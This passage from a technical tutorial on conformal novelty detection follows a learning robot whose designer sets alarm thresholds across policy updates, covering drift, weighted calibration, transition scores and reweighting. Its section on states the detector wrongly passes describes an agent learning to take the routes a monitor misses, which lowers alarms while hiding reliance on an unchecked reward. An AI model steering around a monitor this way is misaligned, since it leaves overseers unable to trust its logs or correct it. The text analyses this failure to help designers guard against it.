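If Rob updates its policy after every episode, there is no single old policy to calibrate on. A shortcut it happens to find through the side room in the third episode can affect every later episode. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that a model causes this kind of feedback just by choosing its next data point. The shifts can accumulate until standard methods for measuring uncertainty fail. The paper formalises one version as multistep feedback covariate shift, in which the choice of inputs depends on all the past data but the distribution of outcomes for a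 given input stays the same.

Data can depend on the past and still be exchangeable, like marbles drawn from a bag without replacement. But a learning agent's behaviour usually shifts in one direction, which makes the order of its data matter. Suppose that while Alice collects calibration data, the share of Rob's visits that are to the room rises steadily from 10% to 60%, averaging 35%. She pools the scores and picks a threshold that 5% of them exceed. If no corridor score is that high, about 14% of room scores must be, since 35% × 14% is about 5%. When she switches the detector on, 60% of Rob's visits are to the room, so the false-alarm rate is already about 8.6%. It would reach about 14% if Rob stopped using the corridor.

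Continued learning appears in the logs as a trend, whereas a single policy update appears as a jump. Alice can compute one threshold from the first half of the calibration data and another from the second half, then check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. She can also start several copies of Rob with different random seeds. If their patterns of visits diverge and stay different, chance events early in the runs are affecting the later data.

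Using a fleet of robots does not necessarily produce independent logs. If the robots share one learning policy, a discovery by one changes what all of them do next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about language-model agents, which may fail in correlated ways if they share a base model or earlier messages.

Alice may also want to retrain the detector on Rob's new data. The old calibration scores, which came from the old detector, are then not comparable with the new detector's scores. If she recomputes them with the new detector, she must not have trained it on the calibration data. Mahrous and Di Pietro avoid both problems by collecting calibration data only after the predictor is final.

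### When the alarm changes the data

A threshold calibrated on the highest score in each episode is still valid if Rob stops at its first alarm, but it may not be if Alice reuses data she collected with the alarm on.

Suppose she recalibrates every month using only the episodes that ended normally. Her first threshold passes 95% of familiar episodes. The second is the 95th percentile of those that passed, so it passes only 0.95², or about 90%, of familiar episodes. After twelve recalibrations the share is 0.95^13, or 51%. Almost half of familiar episodes now raise a false alarm, although neither the building nor Rob's policy has changed.

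Other reactions make high scores more common in the data. Say Rob responds to each alarm by taking two more readings of the same spot, and these score about as high as the first. Out of 100 spots, the five that set off the alarm produce 15 readings, and the other 95 produce one each. The share of readings above the threshold is then 15/110, or 13.6%, instead of 5%.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes this effect in a controller for robots that follow verbal instructions. The controller replans its movements more often when its disagreement score is high, so its data over-represent the states the threshold is supposed to judge. The paper therefore claims the conformal false-alarm rate only for a monitor-only mode, which computes scores on a schedule that does not depend on them. For the adaptive controller, it reports the measured rate next to the intended one.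 It argues that a valid guarantee would require either reweighting or repeated calibration on the controller's own data until the process reaches a fixed point.

A lending example from Mahrous and Di Pietro helps show how strong this feedback is likely to be. A bank lends to applicants whose credit score is above a threshold, and receiving a loan changes the chance that someone defaults. If the bank moves its threshold, the data change only for applicants whose scores lie between the old and new values. The shift is therefore large when many applicants are near the threshold or when a loan strongly affects repayment. Similarly, a small change in Rob's threshold affects only episodes with scores between the two values, so the feedback is weak if few scores fall there and the response to an alarm is mild.

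Alice can detect this effect by silencing the alarm in randomly chosen episodes and recording when it would have sounded. The silent and audible episodes should look alike up to the first alarm. If they differ afterwards, the alarm is changing the data.

Calibration data can also influence behaviour by routes other than the threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses them to determine how far the agent moves from a safe policy towards an optimised one, so everything the agent observes later depends on them. The total variation bound still holds in such cases if the calibration data were sound. Step 2 of the proof works for each calibration set separately, so the rate is at most α plus the average distance over calibration sets.

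### States that the detector wrongly passes

Alice might block every route that raises an alarm, or subtract reward for each alarm. Rob then looks for the highest designed reward among the routes that remain.

Rob might have 1,000 possible routes, 20 of which cross something novel. The detector flags 19 of those 20 and 5% of the familiar ones, leaving 931 familiar routes and one novel one. If Rob chose among these at random, it would take the novel route about once in 930 episodes. But the designed reward is arbitrary on novel ground. If it happens to be higher on the remaining novel route than on the 931 familiar ones, Rob will take the novel route every time. The detector would then miss every novel route Rob drives, even though it flags 95% of the novel routes on the map.

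Rob can learn by trial and error to favour routes the detector misses, even without information about the detector, because alarms reduce its reward and misses do not. A wider search also makes the problem more likely. If each missed route independently has a 10% chance of an inflated reward that beats every familiar route, the risk is 10% with one missed route and 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%, with 50.

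The guarantee on false alarms can hold throughout, since it does not limit misses. This makes the problem hard to see in the logs, where alarms become rarer and the designed reward goes up, just as they would if Rob were improving. Warning signs include visits concentrated on a few states and scores clustered just below the threshold, but to confirm the problem, Alice has to inspect those states herself or measure success by something other than the designed reward.

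Mahrous and Di Pietro discuss a similar problem called strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a favourable decision from a classifier. In their worked example, halving the cost of making changes doubles the size of the change. An agent that can easily try out routes in simulation is in a similar position. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how often trained agents would exploit a detector this way.

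### Fixed weights and the coverage gap

The total variation bound needs calibration data from a single distribution, which a learning agent does not supply. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, by Barber, Candès and colleagues, removes this requirement. Before seeing the data, Alice gives each of her n calibration scores a weight between 0 and 1, usually higher for more recent episodes. The new score has weight 1, which counts towards the total. The threshold is the lowest calibration score such that the calibration scores up to and including it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

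Barber and colleagues call the shortfall of coverage below 1 − α the coverage gap. For a novelty detector, it is the amount by which the false-alarm rate exceeds α. If w_i is the weight of the i-th score, they prove that

coverage gap ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Each d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of old and new data and the distribution of the same sequence with the i-th point and the new point swapped. If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and so is the gap. The result holds for any joint distribution, and the gap can be small even when the whole sequence is not nearly exchangeable. In a noisy series with a slow trend, for example, a single swap may be almost undetectable even though a complete shuffle would be obvious.

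For the sudden change from corridor to side room, each d_i is 0.5, so with 199 equal weights the bound on the false-alarm rate is again about 55%. Weights help more when the change is gradual. Suppose Alice adjusts Rob's policy after each episode on a schedule she fixed in advance, so the episodes remain independent, and each adjustment moves the data distribution by at most 0.001. For independent data, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the i-th point and the new one. The bounds for 199 calibration episodes and α = 5% are as follows.

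| Weights | Bound on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 25% |
| 4% lower for each episode further back | 10% |
| 10% lower for each episode further back | No alarms, because the threshold is infinite |

In the last row the old scores have a total weight of 9, which means the new score holds a tenth of all the weight. That is more than α, so no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold. Alice can discount old data to reduce the effect of drift, but she has to keep enough weight on it to set a threshold.

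Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version of the bound that compares the scores instead of the full data. If the side room differs from the corridor mainly in wall colour, and the score does not depend on colour, most of the difference no longer adds to the bound. Comparing scores also tightens the simpler bound. If the distance between room scores and corridor scores were 0.4, moving half the visits would shift the score distribution by 0.2, and the bound would fall from 55% to 25%.

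In an experiment on Australian electricity usage, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period, while the weighted method stayed close to the target. But electricity usage does not change in response to the prediction intervals, whereas Rob's data depend on what it has learned. Its episodes are therefore not independent, and Alice can't work out d_i from the drift between episodes alone. She also has to fix the weights in advance, before she can see which old episodes resemble the new ones. If she calculates the weights from a known policy change, she is using a different method with different assumptions.

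### Why a mild result may not carry over

In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) add a conformal warning system to an already trained policy. The system warns of failures with a lead time the user chooses, and they prove that the rate of failures without such a warning stays below a limit the user sets. The proof holds for any policy, but only if calibration and test episodes are exchangeable. The researchers tested the system in simulations that included a walking humanoid robot and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. When they deliberately violated exchangeability, the rate of failures without a timely warning rose only gradually, a degradation they call "relatively graceful".

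This is encouraging, but it concerns missed failures, not false alarms. If a policy change increases all the novelty scores, the detector will miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms, and a study that measured only misses would record an improvement.

The effect of a policy change also depends on where the visits go. If Rob had moved half its visits from the first corridor to a second corridor where scores also exceeded the threshold 2% of the time, the distance would still have been 0.5, but the false-alarm rate would have stayed at 5%. Even a gradual decline across several simulated shifts is therefore no basis for predicting what happens when a policy brings the agent to places with much higher scores.

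The thresholds in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* appeared to transfer to new tasks, but those in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* did not transfer between two groups of simulated manipulation tasks. The median disagreement score was 0.023 in one group and 0.012 in the other, and a threshold set to be exceeded in 10% of cases was exceeded in 39%. These tests changed the task rather than the policy, but both kinds of change alter the mix of states in much the same way.

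The same shift can affect similar systems differently. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks that went through the same shift over time during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that coverage fell by different amounts. Lee proposes using a model's reliance on its single most important input as a warning sign that users can check before deployment.

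## Deciding which alarms count as false after the policy changes

When the new policy sent Rob into the cluttered side room more often, every alarm there was false, because Alice trusted her designed reward in that room. She could have collected new calibration data and chosen a higher threshold. Suppose instead that a policy update leads Rob to take a shortcut through a loading bay it had never entered. Alice did not consider loading bays when she wrote the reward, so alarms there are correct, and a higher threshold would silence many of them. The logs look similar in both cases, with more alarms than before and most of them in one place. The cases differ in whether Alice trusts the reward in that place, which a novelty score does not measure.

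### Two aims for one threshold

To limit interruptions, Alice wants alarms on at most 5% of all steps under the current policy. She also wants an alarm whenever Rob is outside the conditions in which she trusts the reward, however often that happens. While the policy is fixed and Rob stays almost entirely within the reference conditions, one threshold can serve both aims, because the alarm rate over all steps nearly equals the false-alarm rate.

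Suppose the new policy spends 20% of its steps in the loading bay, where every score is higher than any in the old data. Scores on the other 80% have the same distribution as before. If Alice keeps the old threshold, the detector flags every step in the bay and 5% of the rest, so it raises an alarm on 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 24% of steps. That is almost five times her budget, although only one alarm in six is false.

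If she instead recalibrates on the new data so that 5% of all steps raise an alarm, the highest 5% of scores all come from the loading bay. The detector then flags only a quarter of the steps there. It raises no false alarms at all, but on the remaining three quarters Rob follows a reward that nobody has checked for such a place. The shortfall grows with the time Rob spends in the bay:

| Share of steps in the loading bay | Alarm rate with the old threshold | Share of the bay flagged with the old threshold | Share of the bay flagged after recalibration |
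|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 9.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 24% | 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 100% | 10% |

A better novelty score would not resolve the conflict, because even a perfect detector that flags the whole bay must raise an alarm on 20% of steps, four times the budget. To achieve both aims, Alice has to change something other than the threshold. She could keep Rob out of the bay, or inspect it and correct the reward, after which the bay would belong to the reference conditions.

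### The null hypothesis behind each aim

A statistical test measures the evidence against an assumption called the null hypothesis. For a detector, this assumption describes the situation in which there is nothing to report. An alarm is false if the null hypothesis is true, so Alice decides which alarms count as false when she chooses it.

The ordinary conformal threshold tests whether new data are exchangeable with the calibration data. This test is suitable for guarding the reward if the calibration set contains only states where Alice trusts the reward. But exchangeability is stricter than she needs, because it depends on how often states occur as well as which ones do. Extra visits to the side room violate exchangeability even though nothing in the room is novel.

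Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) show the same problem in *WATCH*, using a model that makes predictions from survey data on medical expenses. After 500 of 3,000 test cases, they changed the mix of people. The model's prediction intervals contained the true value more often than the 90% target required, yet an ordinary conformal monitor raised an alarm. The data had changed, so the alarm was correct in that sense, but it was no use to anyone who wanted to know whether the predictions had become unreliable.

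For the interruption budget, Alice needs a null hypothesis that takes the policy change as given. One option is that the new data are distributed like the old data reweighted by the known change in policy, so that an old state counts for more if the new policy visits it more often. Extra visits to the side room are consistent with this hypothesis, but visits to the loading bay are not, because the old policy never went there and Alice has no old data from it to reweight.

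The result would be different if the old policy had strayed into the bay on one step in 1,000 and Alice had left those steps in the calibration set. The new policy visits the bay 200 times as often, so the bay would make up 20% of the reweighted data. A threshold set on that data would again flag only a quarter of the bay. Reweighting therefore discounts everything that the policy change can explain, whether or not Alice trusts the reward there. To use reweighting and still catch states where she doesn't trust the reward, she has to remove those states from the calibration set first.

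Another null hypothesis is that the next state, given the current state and action, has the same distribution as before. It places no condition on how often Rob visits a state or picks an action. The table shows which of the three hypotheses is true after each of three events. In the table, the loading bay has the same kind of floor as the corridor, and the policy stays the same in the last row.

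| Event | New data exchangeable with old | New data are old data reweighted for the policy change | Next state distributed as before, given state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob visits the familiar side room more often | False | True | True |
| Rob enters the loading bay for the first time | False | False | True |
| A cleaner waxes the corridor and Rob's wheels slip | False | False | False |

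### Telling a changed agent from a changed world

The transition hypothesis can separate a change in the agent from a change in its surroundings because the two affect different factors in the probability of an episode:

P(episode) = P(first state) × the product over all steps of π(action | state) × P(next state | state, action)

Here π is the policy. A new policy changes only the π factors, while a slippery floor changes the factors for the next state. So a transition score that compares each next state with what usually follows the same state and action can stay low after a policy update but rise when the floor becomes slippery. This works only if the score accounts for the action and for how predictable each transition normally is.

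Mittag and colleagues explain why the model needs the action as an input. A model that predicts the next state from the current state alone averages over the actions the policy would take. Suppose Rob used to turn left at a fork on 95% of its visits. A model that doesn't receive the action predicts that Rob will end up on the left, so if the new policy prefers the right, ordinary right turns look like a change in the world. The detector that Prashant and colleagues built has this limitation, because its networks receive only the current state. That works while one policy determines the action, but a policy update could set off alarms even if the world hasn't changed.

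Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors and found that including the action raised the average AUC by only 0.010 and brought the first alarm forward by about six steps. But the policies they tested were frozen and nearly deterministic, so the action was already mostly predictable from the state. They expect a larger benefit when actions are more varied, though they did not test this or the effect of a policy update.

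An example shows why Alice needs to allow for predictability. Suppose Rob tries to move 50 cm at each step, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm in the corridor and 5 cm on the side room's carpet. Under the old policy, with 90% of visits in the corridor, about 5% of errors exceed 3.4 cm. With 60% of visits in the side room, about 30% do, even though Rob's wheels and both floors are unchanged. If Alice divides each error by the standard deviation for that floor, 5% of the results exceed 1.96 in either place, and therefore under any policy that visits the two.

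This stability depends on her model of the errors. If she has little data from the carpet and underestimates the spread there, a policy that sends Rob there more often will again raise too many alarms. In a place Rob has never visited, she can't check the model at all, and a high score may mean only that the model lacks data from there. Transition alarms are therefore better evidence of a changed world when they follow actions that Rob has often taken in the same state.

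The line between the agent and its world also depends on which action Alice logs. If a motor sticks, Rob's movement differs from the one its policy commanded. Mittag and colleagues record the commanded action, so a stuck motor shows up as a change in how the world responds. If Alice recorded the executed movement instead, each transition could look normal and the fault would resemble a change of policy.

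Prinster and colleagues make a similar distinction for predictive models by running two monitors. In their example, a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from data such as age. One monitor checks only the inputs. The other checks whether outcomes still match the predictions after adjusting for changes in the inputs. If the hospital begins to see more young adults, who were well represented in the training data, only the first monitor should react. If a new microbe makes the infection more severe in children, only the second should. Both react if the patients are much older than those in the training data, because the adjustment can't make up for missing examples.

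For Rob, the state and action would be the inputs and the next state would be the outcome. An alarm from the input monitor alone would suggest that the agent had changed, and an alarm from the transition monitor alone would suggest that the world had changed. If both raised alarms, Alice could not tell whether Rob had only gone somewhere its model did not cover or the world had also changed. She can reduce this ambiguity by not updating the policy on the day the cleaner waxes the floor.

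### States with familiar dynamics

A transition score is a poor way to detect places the designed reward doesn't cover, because a place Alice didn't consider when she designed the reward can still be physically ordinary. If the loading bay has the same concrete floor as the corridor, Rob moves just as the model predicts, so the transition scores are ordinary and the detector flags about 5% of steps there, the same as anywhere else. But the bay might contain an emergency exit, and if the reward has no penalty for blocking one, Rob could park across it without any unusual transition. The score would also fail to distinguish lava from dirt if Rob rolled onto both equally smoothly.

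Mittag and colleagues acknowledge this gap and test a score that measures how far a state and action are from the usual combinations. Alone, it ranked tenth of the fifteen detectors. Combining it with their transition score did not raise the AUC and delayed the first alarm by about five steps. But the main comparison used noisy sensors, missing readings, shifted observations and stuck actuators. None of these put a healthy agent in an unfamiliar place where its actions had their usual effects, so the result is weak evidence against scoring states when the purpose is to guard a reward.

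In practice, state scores and transition scores also overlap in what they detect. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on one frozen policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. When the observed states shifted abruptly, a score for how rare each state is did best (AUC 0.997). When movements became larger than normal, a transition model did best (AUC 0.927). A stuck engine control changes how the craft responds to commands, yet the state score did best there too (AUC 0.919), probably because the fault drove the craft into unusual states. Alice therefore can't diagnose a cause just from which score rose first.

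Neither kind of score changes when only the reward changes. When Mittag and colleagues let only the recorded reward drift, the scores of all fifteen detectors stayed identical because none of them used the reward. A separate detector that did use it had an AUC that rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the drift became more severe. If Alice's reward signal can develop faults, she needs a separate check on it.

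### What researchers mean by out-of-distribution

Reinforcement learning researchers usually call novelty detection out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Prashant and colleagues note that earlier studies did not agree on what the term means for an agent. The competing definitions lead to different answers about the loading bay.

Several papers define novelty as a change in the environment. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, aim to detect changes in the dynamics quickly and with few false alarms. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish sensory anomalies, which alter what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which alter how the environment responds to actions. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) restricts "novelty" to unanticipated,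 permanent changes in observations or dynamics, which excludes isolated sensor errors.

Under all these definitions, first visits to an unchanged loading bay are not novel. A routine policy update therefore does not count as an anomaly, so engineers can concentrate on changes they did not make themselves. The sensors can also change when neither the policy nor the world does. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera, which causes a run of similar errors. They argue that methods that compare predicted and actual next states are unlikely to detect such errors if the errors have little effect on the transitions.

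Other definitions depend on the agent's experience. *DEEDEE* (2025) describes an environment as OOD when the experiences gathered there fall outside the training distribution. Experience depends on the policy, so under this definition an unchanged building could become OOD after a policy update. Prashant and colleagues include changes in the environment but add state-based OOD, which covers states the agent encountered too rarely in training. The loading bay would qualify if Rob had not trained there. The argument for including such states is that an agent may act badly wherever it has had little practice, even if the environment hasn't changed. Their detector had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.94 for rarely visited states in four simulated environments.

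Novelty can also be relative to the current policy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define abnormal states as those beyond the scope of a policy. During training, they keep re-estimating their detector on a moving window of recent data and delete the states it flags from the agent's training data. A moving reference makes sense there because an improving agent keeps reaching new states, and a detector fixed at the start might delete examples the agent needs to learn from. But if Alice used a moving window to guard her reward, the loading bay could gradually become part of the reference data just because Rob went there often.

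*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that OOD in reinforcement learning concerns the agent's interactions with its environment, while in other kinds of machine learning it concerns data. It describes a safety wrapper that checks whether observed behaviour is consistent with learned behaviour. This check could catch an unauthorised change in how Rob acts, but Alice would have to reset it after each update she made on purpose.

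None of these definitions depends on what the designer had in mind when writing the reward. Prashant and colleagues assume that the reward for each state stays valid from training to deployment, but Alice can't assume this. If Rob had trained in the loading bay for months, the bay would be familiar by every measure based on experience, and the reward could still be wrong there. If the alarms are meant to guard against a wrong reward, Alice has to choose the reference conditions by her own judgement of where she trusts the reward.

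### Choosing an aim and a threshold

If an alarm makes Rob stop following the designed reward, Alice should use the trusted conditions as her reference. She keeps a calibration set of only states she has vetted, and adds a new place only after checking the reward there, no matter how often Rob visits it. If the policy change only affects how often Rob visits familiar places, she can use a separate threshold for each place or reweight the vetted data.

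The resulting alarms may be too many for her to answer one by one, but she can answer them in groups. The loading bay produces 200 alarms in 1,000 steps, and Rob could combine these into a single request to check the bay. Her approval might then also cover something new that appears in the bay later, so it should apply only to states that resemble those she inspected.

The interruption budget is the better aim when a person uses the alarms to divide limited time and a missed state does no immediate harm. An engineer who can review 50 of every 1,000 logged steps gains little from an unranked list of 240. Recalibrating on the current policy's data selects the 50 with the highest scores. The other steps may still be unsafe, because the limit depends on the engineer's time, not on how much Alice trusts the reward.

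To find worn wheels, faulty motors or slippery floors, Alice should use a transition score that accounts for the action. She can keep it running through policy updates if its error model remains accurate in the states the new policy visits. She should not rely on it alone to guard the reward.

Alice needs two thresholds when Rob has a safe response that takes little effort but calling her takes much more. In the example, Rob could switch to a cautious fallback policy on the 24% of steps above the old threshold, and call her on the 5% above the recalibrated one. Over 1,000 steps, that means 240 switches and 50 calls. If the fallback changes where Rob goes, Alice has to set the threshold for calls using data collected with the fallback active. She also has to check that the fallback is safe in the bay, because stopping in front of a reversing lorry would be dangerous. If Rob has no safe fallback,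 a second threshold doesn't solve the problem, and Alice should keep him out of the bay until she has checked the reward there.

A single threshold is enough when recalibration would lower the old one, for example if a new policy kept Rob in the corridor. With the lower threshold, Alice would detect more novel states and still stay within her budget.

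## Reweighting the calibration data for a new policy

When a new policy sends Rob into the side room more often, Alice's old calibration data contain the right kinds of visit in the wrong proportions. She can correct the proportions by weighting each old visit by how much more or less often the new policy makes such visits. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves that a conformal threshold computed from weighted data keeps its guarantee if the weights are correct. Weighting suits Alice only if she wants to discount changes in where Rob goes and her calibration data come only from conditions in which she trusts the reward.

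### The weighted threshold and p-value

The weight of a visit is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The corridor's share of visits fell from 90% to 40%, so a corridor visit has weight 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The side room's share rose from 10% to 60%, so a visit there has weight 0.6/0.1, or 6. The method assumes covariate shift, which here means that the new policy changes how often Rob is in each place but not how the scores are distributed within each place.

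Alice then finds the threshold as she would with the fixed weights of Barber and colleagues, except that the new visit has its own weight, w, instead of 1. W is the total weight of the n calibration visits and the new one. The threshold is the lowest calibration score for which the calibration visits scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least (1 − α)W. If all n calibration visits together have less weight than that, the threshold is infinite.

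With plenty of data, the method sets a higher threshold, which 0.5% of corridor scores and 8% of room scores exceed. The new policy's false-alarm rate is then 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 8%, which is 5% again instead of 20%. Under the old policy, this threshold would have given a rate of only 1.25%. But the detector now misses any novel state that scores between the old threshold and the new one.

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, express the same idea as a p-value. With their scores turned round so that high values signal novelty, the formula is

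p = (w + total weight of calibration scores ≥ new score) / (w + total weight of all calibration scores)

An alarm at p ≤ α gives exactly the same decisions as the weighted threshold.

Because w appears in the formula, the threshold depends on where Rob is. Suppose Alice has 200 independent calibration visits, 180 to the corridor and 20 to the room. The corridor weights add up to 80 and the room weights to 120, for a total of 200. For a new visit to the room, W is 206, and 5% of that is 10.3. Subtracting the new visit's own weight of 6 leaves 4.3, which is less than the weight of one old room visit, so the detector raises an alarm in the room only if the new score exceeds all 20 old room scores. For a new corridor visit, the same calculation leaves 9.6, so one room score and eight corridor scores can lie above the threshold.

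### Why the weights restore the guarantee

The proof adapts the earlier card argument, in which exchangeability made each card equally likely to be the new one. Now suppose the old states are independent draws from a distribution P and the new state comes from Q.

1. The probability that card i is the new one is proportional to its probability under Q times the probability of all the other cards under P.
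2. Divide by the probability of all n + 1 cards under P, which is the same whichever card is new. What remains is card i's probability under Q divided by its probability under P, which is its weight.
3. Card i is therefore the new one with probability equal to its weight divided by W.
4. The alarm sounds only if the new card belongs to a group at the top of the ranking that holds at most a share α of W. The probability of this is at most α.

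Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, because the number cancels in step 3. Alice therefore needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor.

### Weights for whole episodes

Alice may not know the weights 0.44 and 6 before she has run the new policy, because the share of visits to a place depends on the building as well as on the policy. For whole episodes, she can calculate the weights in advance. The probability of an episode is, as before, a product of terms for the starting state, the actions and the next states. Dividing this probability under the new policy by the same probability under the old one gives the weight. The starting state has the same probability under both policies, so that term cancels. So does every term for the next state, because the building responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. The ratio that remains is

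weight = product over all steps of π_new(action | state) / π_old(action | state)

Alice doesn't need a model of the building to compute an episode's weight. If Rob used to turn in at each door with probability 10% and now does so with probability 60%, an old episode in which it turned in at one door and passed another gets (0.6/0.1) × (0.4/0.9), or about 2.7.

The calculation is right only if Rob logged everything the policy used to make each choice, along with the probability it gave to the chosen action. Rob must also start episodes the same way as before, and the old policy must have been random enough to have tried what the new one does. If the old policy always went straight on at a fork where the new one always turns left, no old episode shows what happens on the left.

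Alice can still delete episodes that entered places where she doesn't trust the reward. The remaining episodes follow the old policy's distribution restricted to trusted conditions, and she wants to compare them with the new policy's distribution under the same restriction. Each restriction divides the probabilities by a constant, and these constants cancel when the weights are normalised. The 5% limit then applies to new episodes that stay within trusted conditions. Jin and Candès make the corresponding assumption for outlier detection, that familiar test cases follow a reweighted version of the calibration distribution while outliers can follow any distribution.

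If Rob has to react during an episode, Alice can't compute the exact threshold in time, because it depends on the new episode's weight, which she can't compute until the last action. A larger weight for the new episode always raises the threshold, so she can substitute the largest weight any episode could have and keep the guarantee. But this maximum is often enormous unless she has limited how far the new policy may depart from the old one. Without such a limit, the method suits a review of finished episodes better than a live alarm.

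### Where the alarm falls silent

The old policy never took Rob into the loading bay, so no calibration episode goes there, and any new episode that does has an infinite likelihood ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the old distribution gives some probability to everything the new one can produce. Prinster and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on conformal guarantees for any data distribution, show that a new point that violates this assumption receives all the weight, given a suitable definition of the probabilities. The p-value is then 1 and the threshold is infinite, so the alarm does not sound however high the score is.

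This technically satisfies the guarantee, because a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. But exact reweighting can therefore disable the detector where Alice needs it most.

The alarm also cannot sound in familiar places when the new visit's share of W is greater than α. Suppose Alice has only 100 calibration visits, 90 to the corridor and 10 to the room. Their weights add up to 100, and a new room visit has a share of 6/106, or 5.7%, so even the highest score there cannot raise an alarm at the 5% level. An alarm is possible only if the calibration weights add up to at least 1/α − 1 times the new visit's weight. For a room visit at the 5% level, that is 19 × 6 = 114, whereas the ordinary method needs only 19 calibration scores.

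An infinite result from a prediction method is easy to notice because the prediction set contains every possible answer. Prinster and colleagues suggest that this could prompt the system to defer to an expert. But a novelty detector with an infinite threshold looks just like one that has found nothing unusual, so Alice should have Rob send a separate warning whenever the new visit's share exceeds α. The 5% limit doesn't cover these warnings, but without them Rob would carry on as if it had passed a check.

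Randomisation can also help. In one version of their p-value, Jin and Candès multiply the new point's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1, which makes the error rate exact when scores have no ties. In the example with 100 visits, a room score above all the others would then raise an alarm 88% of the time. In the loading bay, though, the p-value would equal the random number, so the alarm would sound 5% of the time regardless of the score.

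### Long episodes use up the data

Even when no single weight is too large, uneven weights make the threshold less reliable, because a few calibration scores largely determine it. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted points that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Alice's 200 visits, with weights of 0.44 and 6, are worth about 53.

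When whole episodes are weighted, the loss compounds at every step. Suppose Rob faces a two-way choice at each step, and a policy update moves the probabilities from 50/50 to 60/40. Each choice then multiplies the episode's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. These factors are equally likely under the old policy, so their average is 1 and their average square is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. After T steps, the average squared weight is 1.04^T, so n episodes have an effective sample size of about n/1.04^T. The table shows the result for 1,000 calibration episodes. Its last column assumes that α is 5% and that the weights add up to 1,000, their expected total.

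| Steps per episode | Effective number of episodes | New episodes with an infinite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 676 | 0% |
| 50 | 141 | 1% |
| 100 | 20 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.4 | 53% |

The rule of thumb can't give an effective size below 1 for an actual sample, but the figure of 0.4 comes from the expected weights. It means that a large part of the total weight belongs to episodes so rare under the old policy that 1,000 runs contain only a handful of them, if any. In most samples the weights will therefore add up to less than 1,000, which makes infinite thresholds even more common than the table indicates. Alice can check for this by averaging the weights over all the old policy's episodes. The average should be close to 1, and if it is well below 1, her data probably lack the episodes that matter most to the new policy.

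Policies with continuous actions have the same problem. For example, a robot arm might have seven joints whose commands include normally distributed noise. If a new policy shifts the average command at each joint by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, 1,000 calibration episodes are worth about 30 after 50 steps and less than a thousandth of one episode after 200.

Cutting episodes into shorter pieces only partly solves this. If Alice splits 200 steps into four blocks of 50, each block's weight contains 50 action ratios instead of 200, but the starting-state term cancels only for the first block. How often Rob begins the third block in the side room depends on what the policy did in the first two, so Alice would have to estimate the ratio of starting-state probabilities under the new and old policies.

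She can do better if the policy affects the scores through only a few variables. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a case in which a person's ancestry influences their genes, which in turn influence their life expectancy. If only the mix of ancestries has changed, the weights can be ratios of ancestry frequencies, with no need to compare distributions of entire genomes. The weights 0.44 and 6 were calculated with the same shortcut. Rob's camera images are complicated, but if the images within each place look the same under both policies, Alice needs only the two places' shares of visits. This assumption would fail if the new policy made Rob move faster and take blurrier pictures.

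### Estimated weights

If Alice doesn't know the weights, she can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old data from new. When the classifier gives a state a probability p̂ of being new, the estimated weight is p̂/(1 − p̂), up to a constant. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five variables. They created the shift by resampling the test data, set a target coverage of 90%, and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits, each with about 375 calibration points.

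| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | No shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary conformal | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated weights | Shifted | 91.0% |

The two classifiers the researchers tried, logistic regression and random forests, gave the same average coverage. Coverage varied more from split to split with weighting than with the ordinary method on unshifted data. When the researchers cut the ordinary method's calibration set to the effective sample size, its coverage varied by almost the same amount, so the loss of data accounted for the extra variation.

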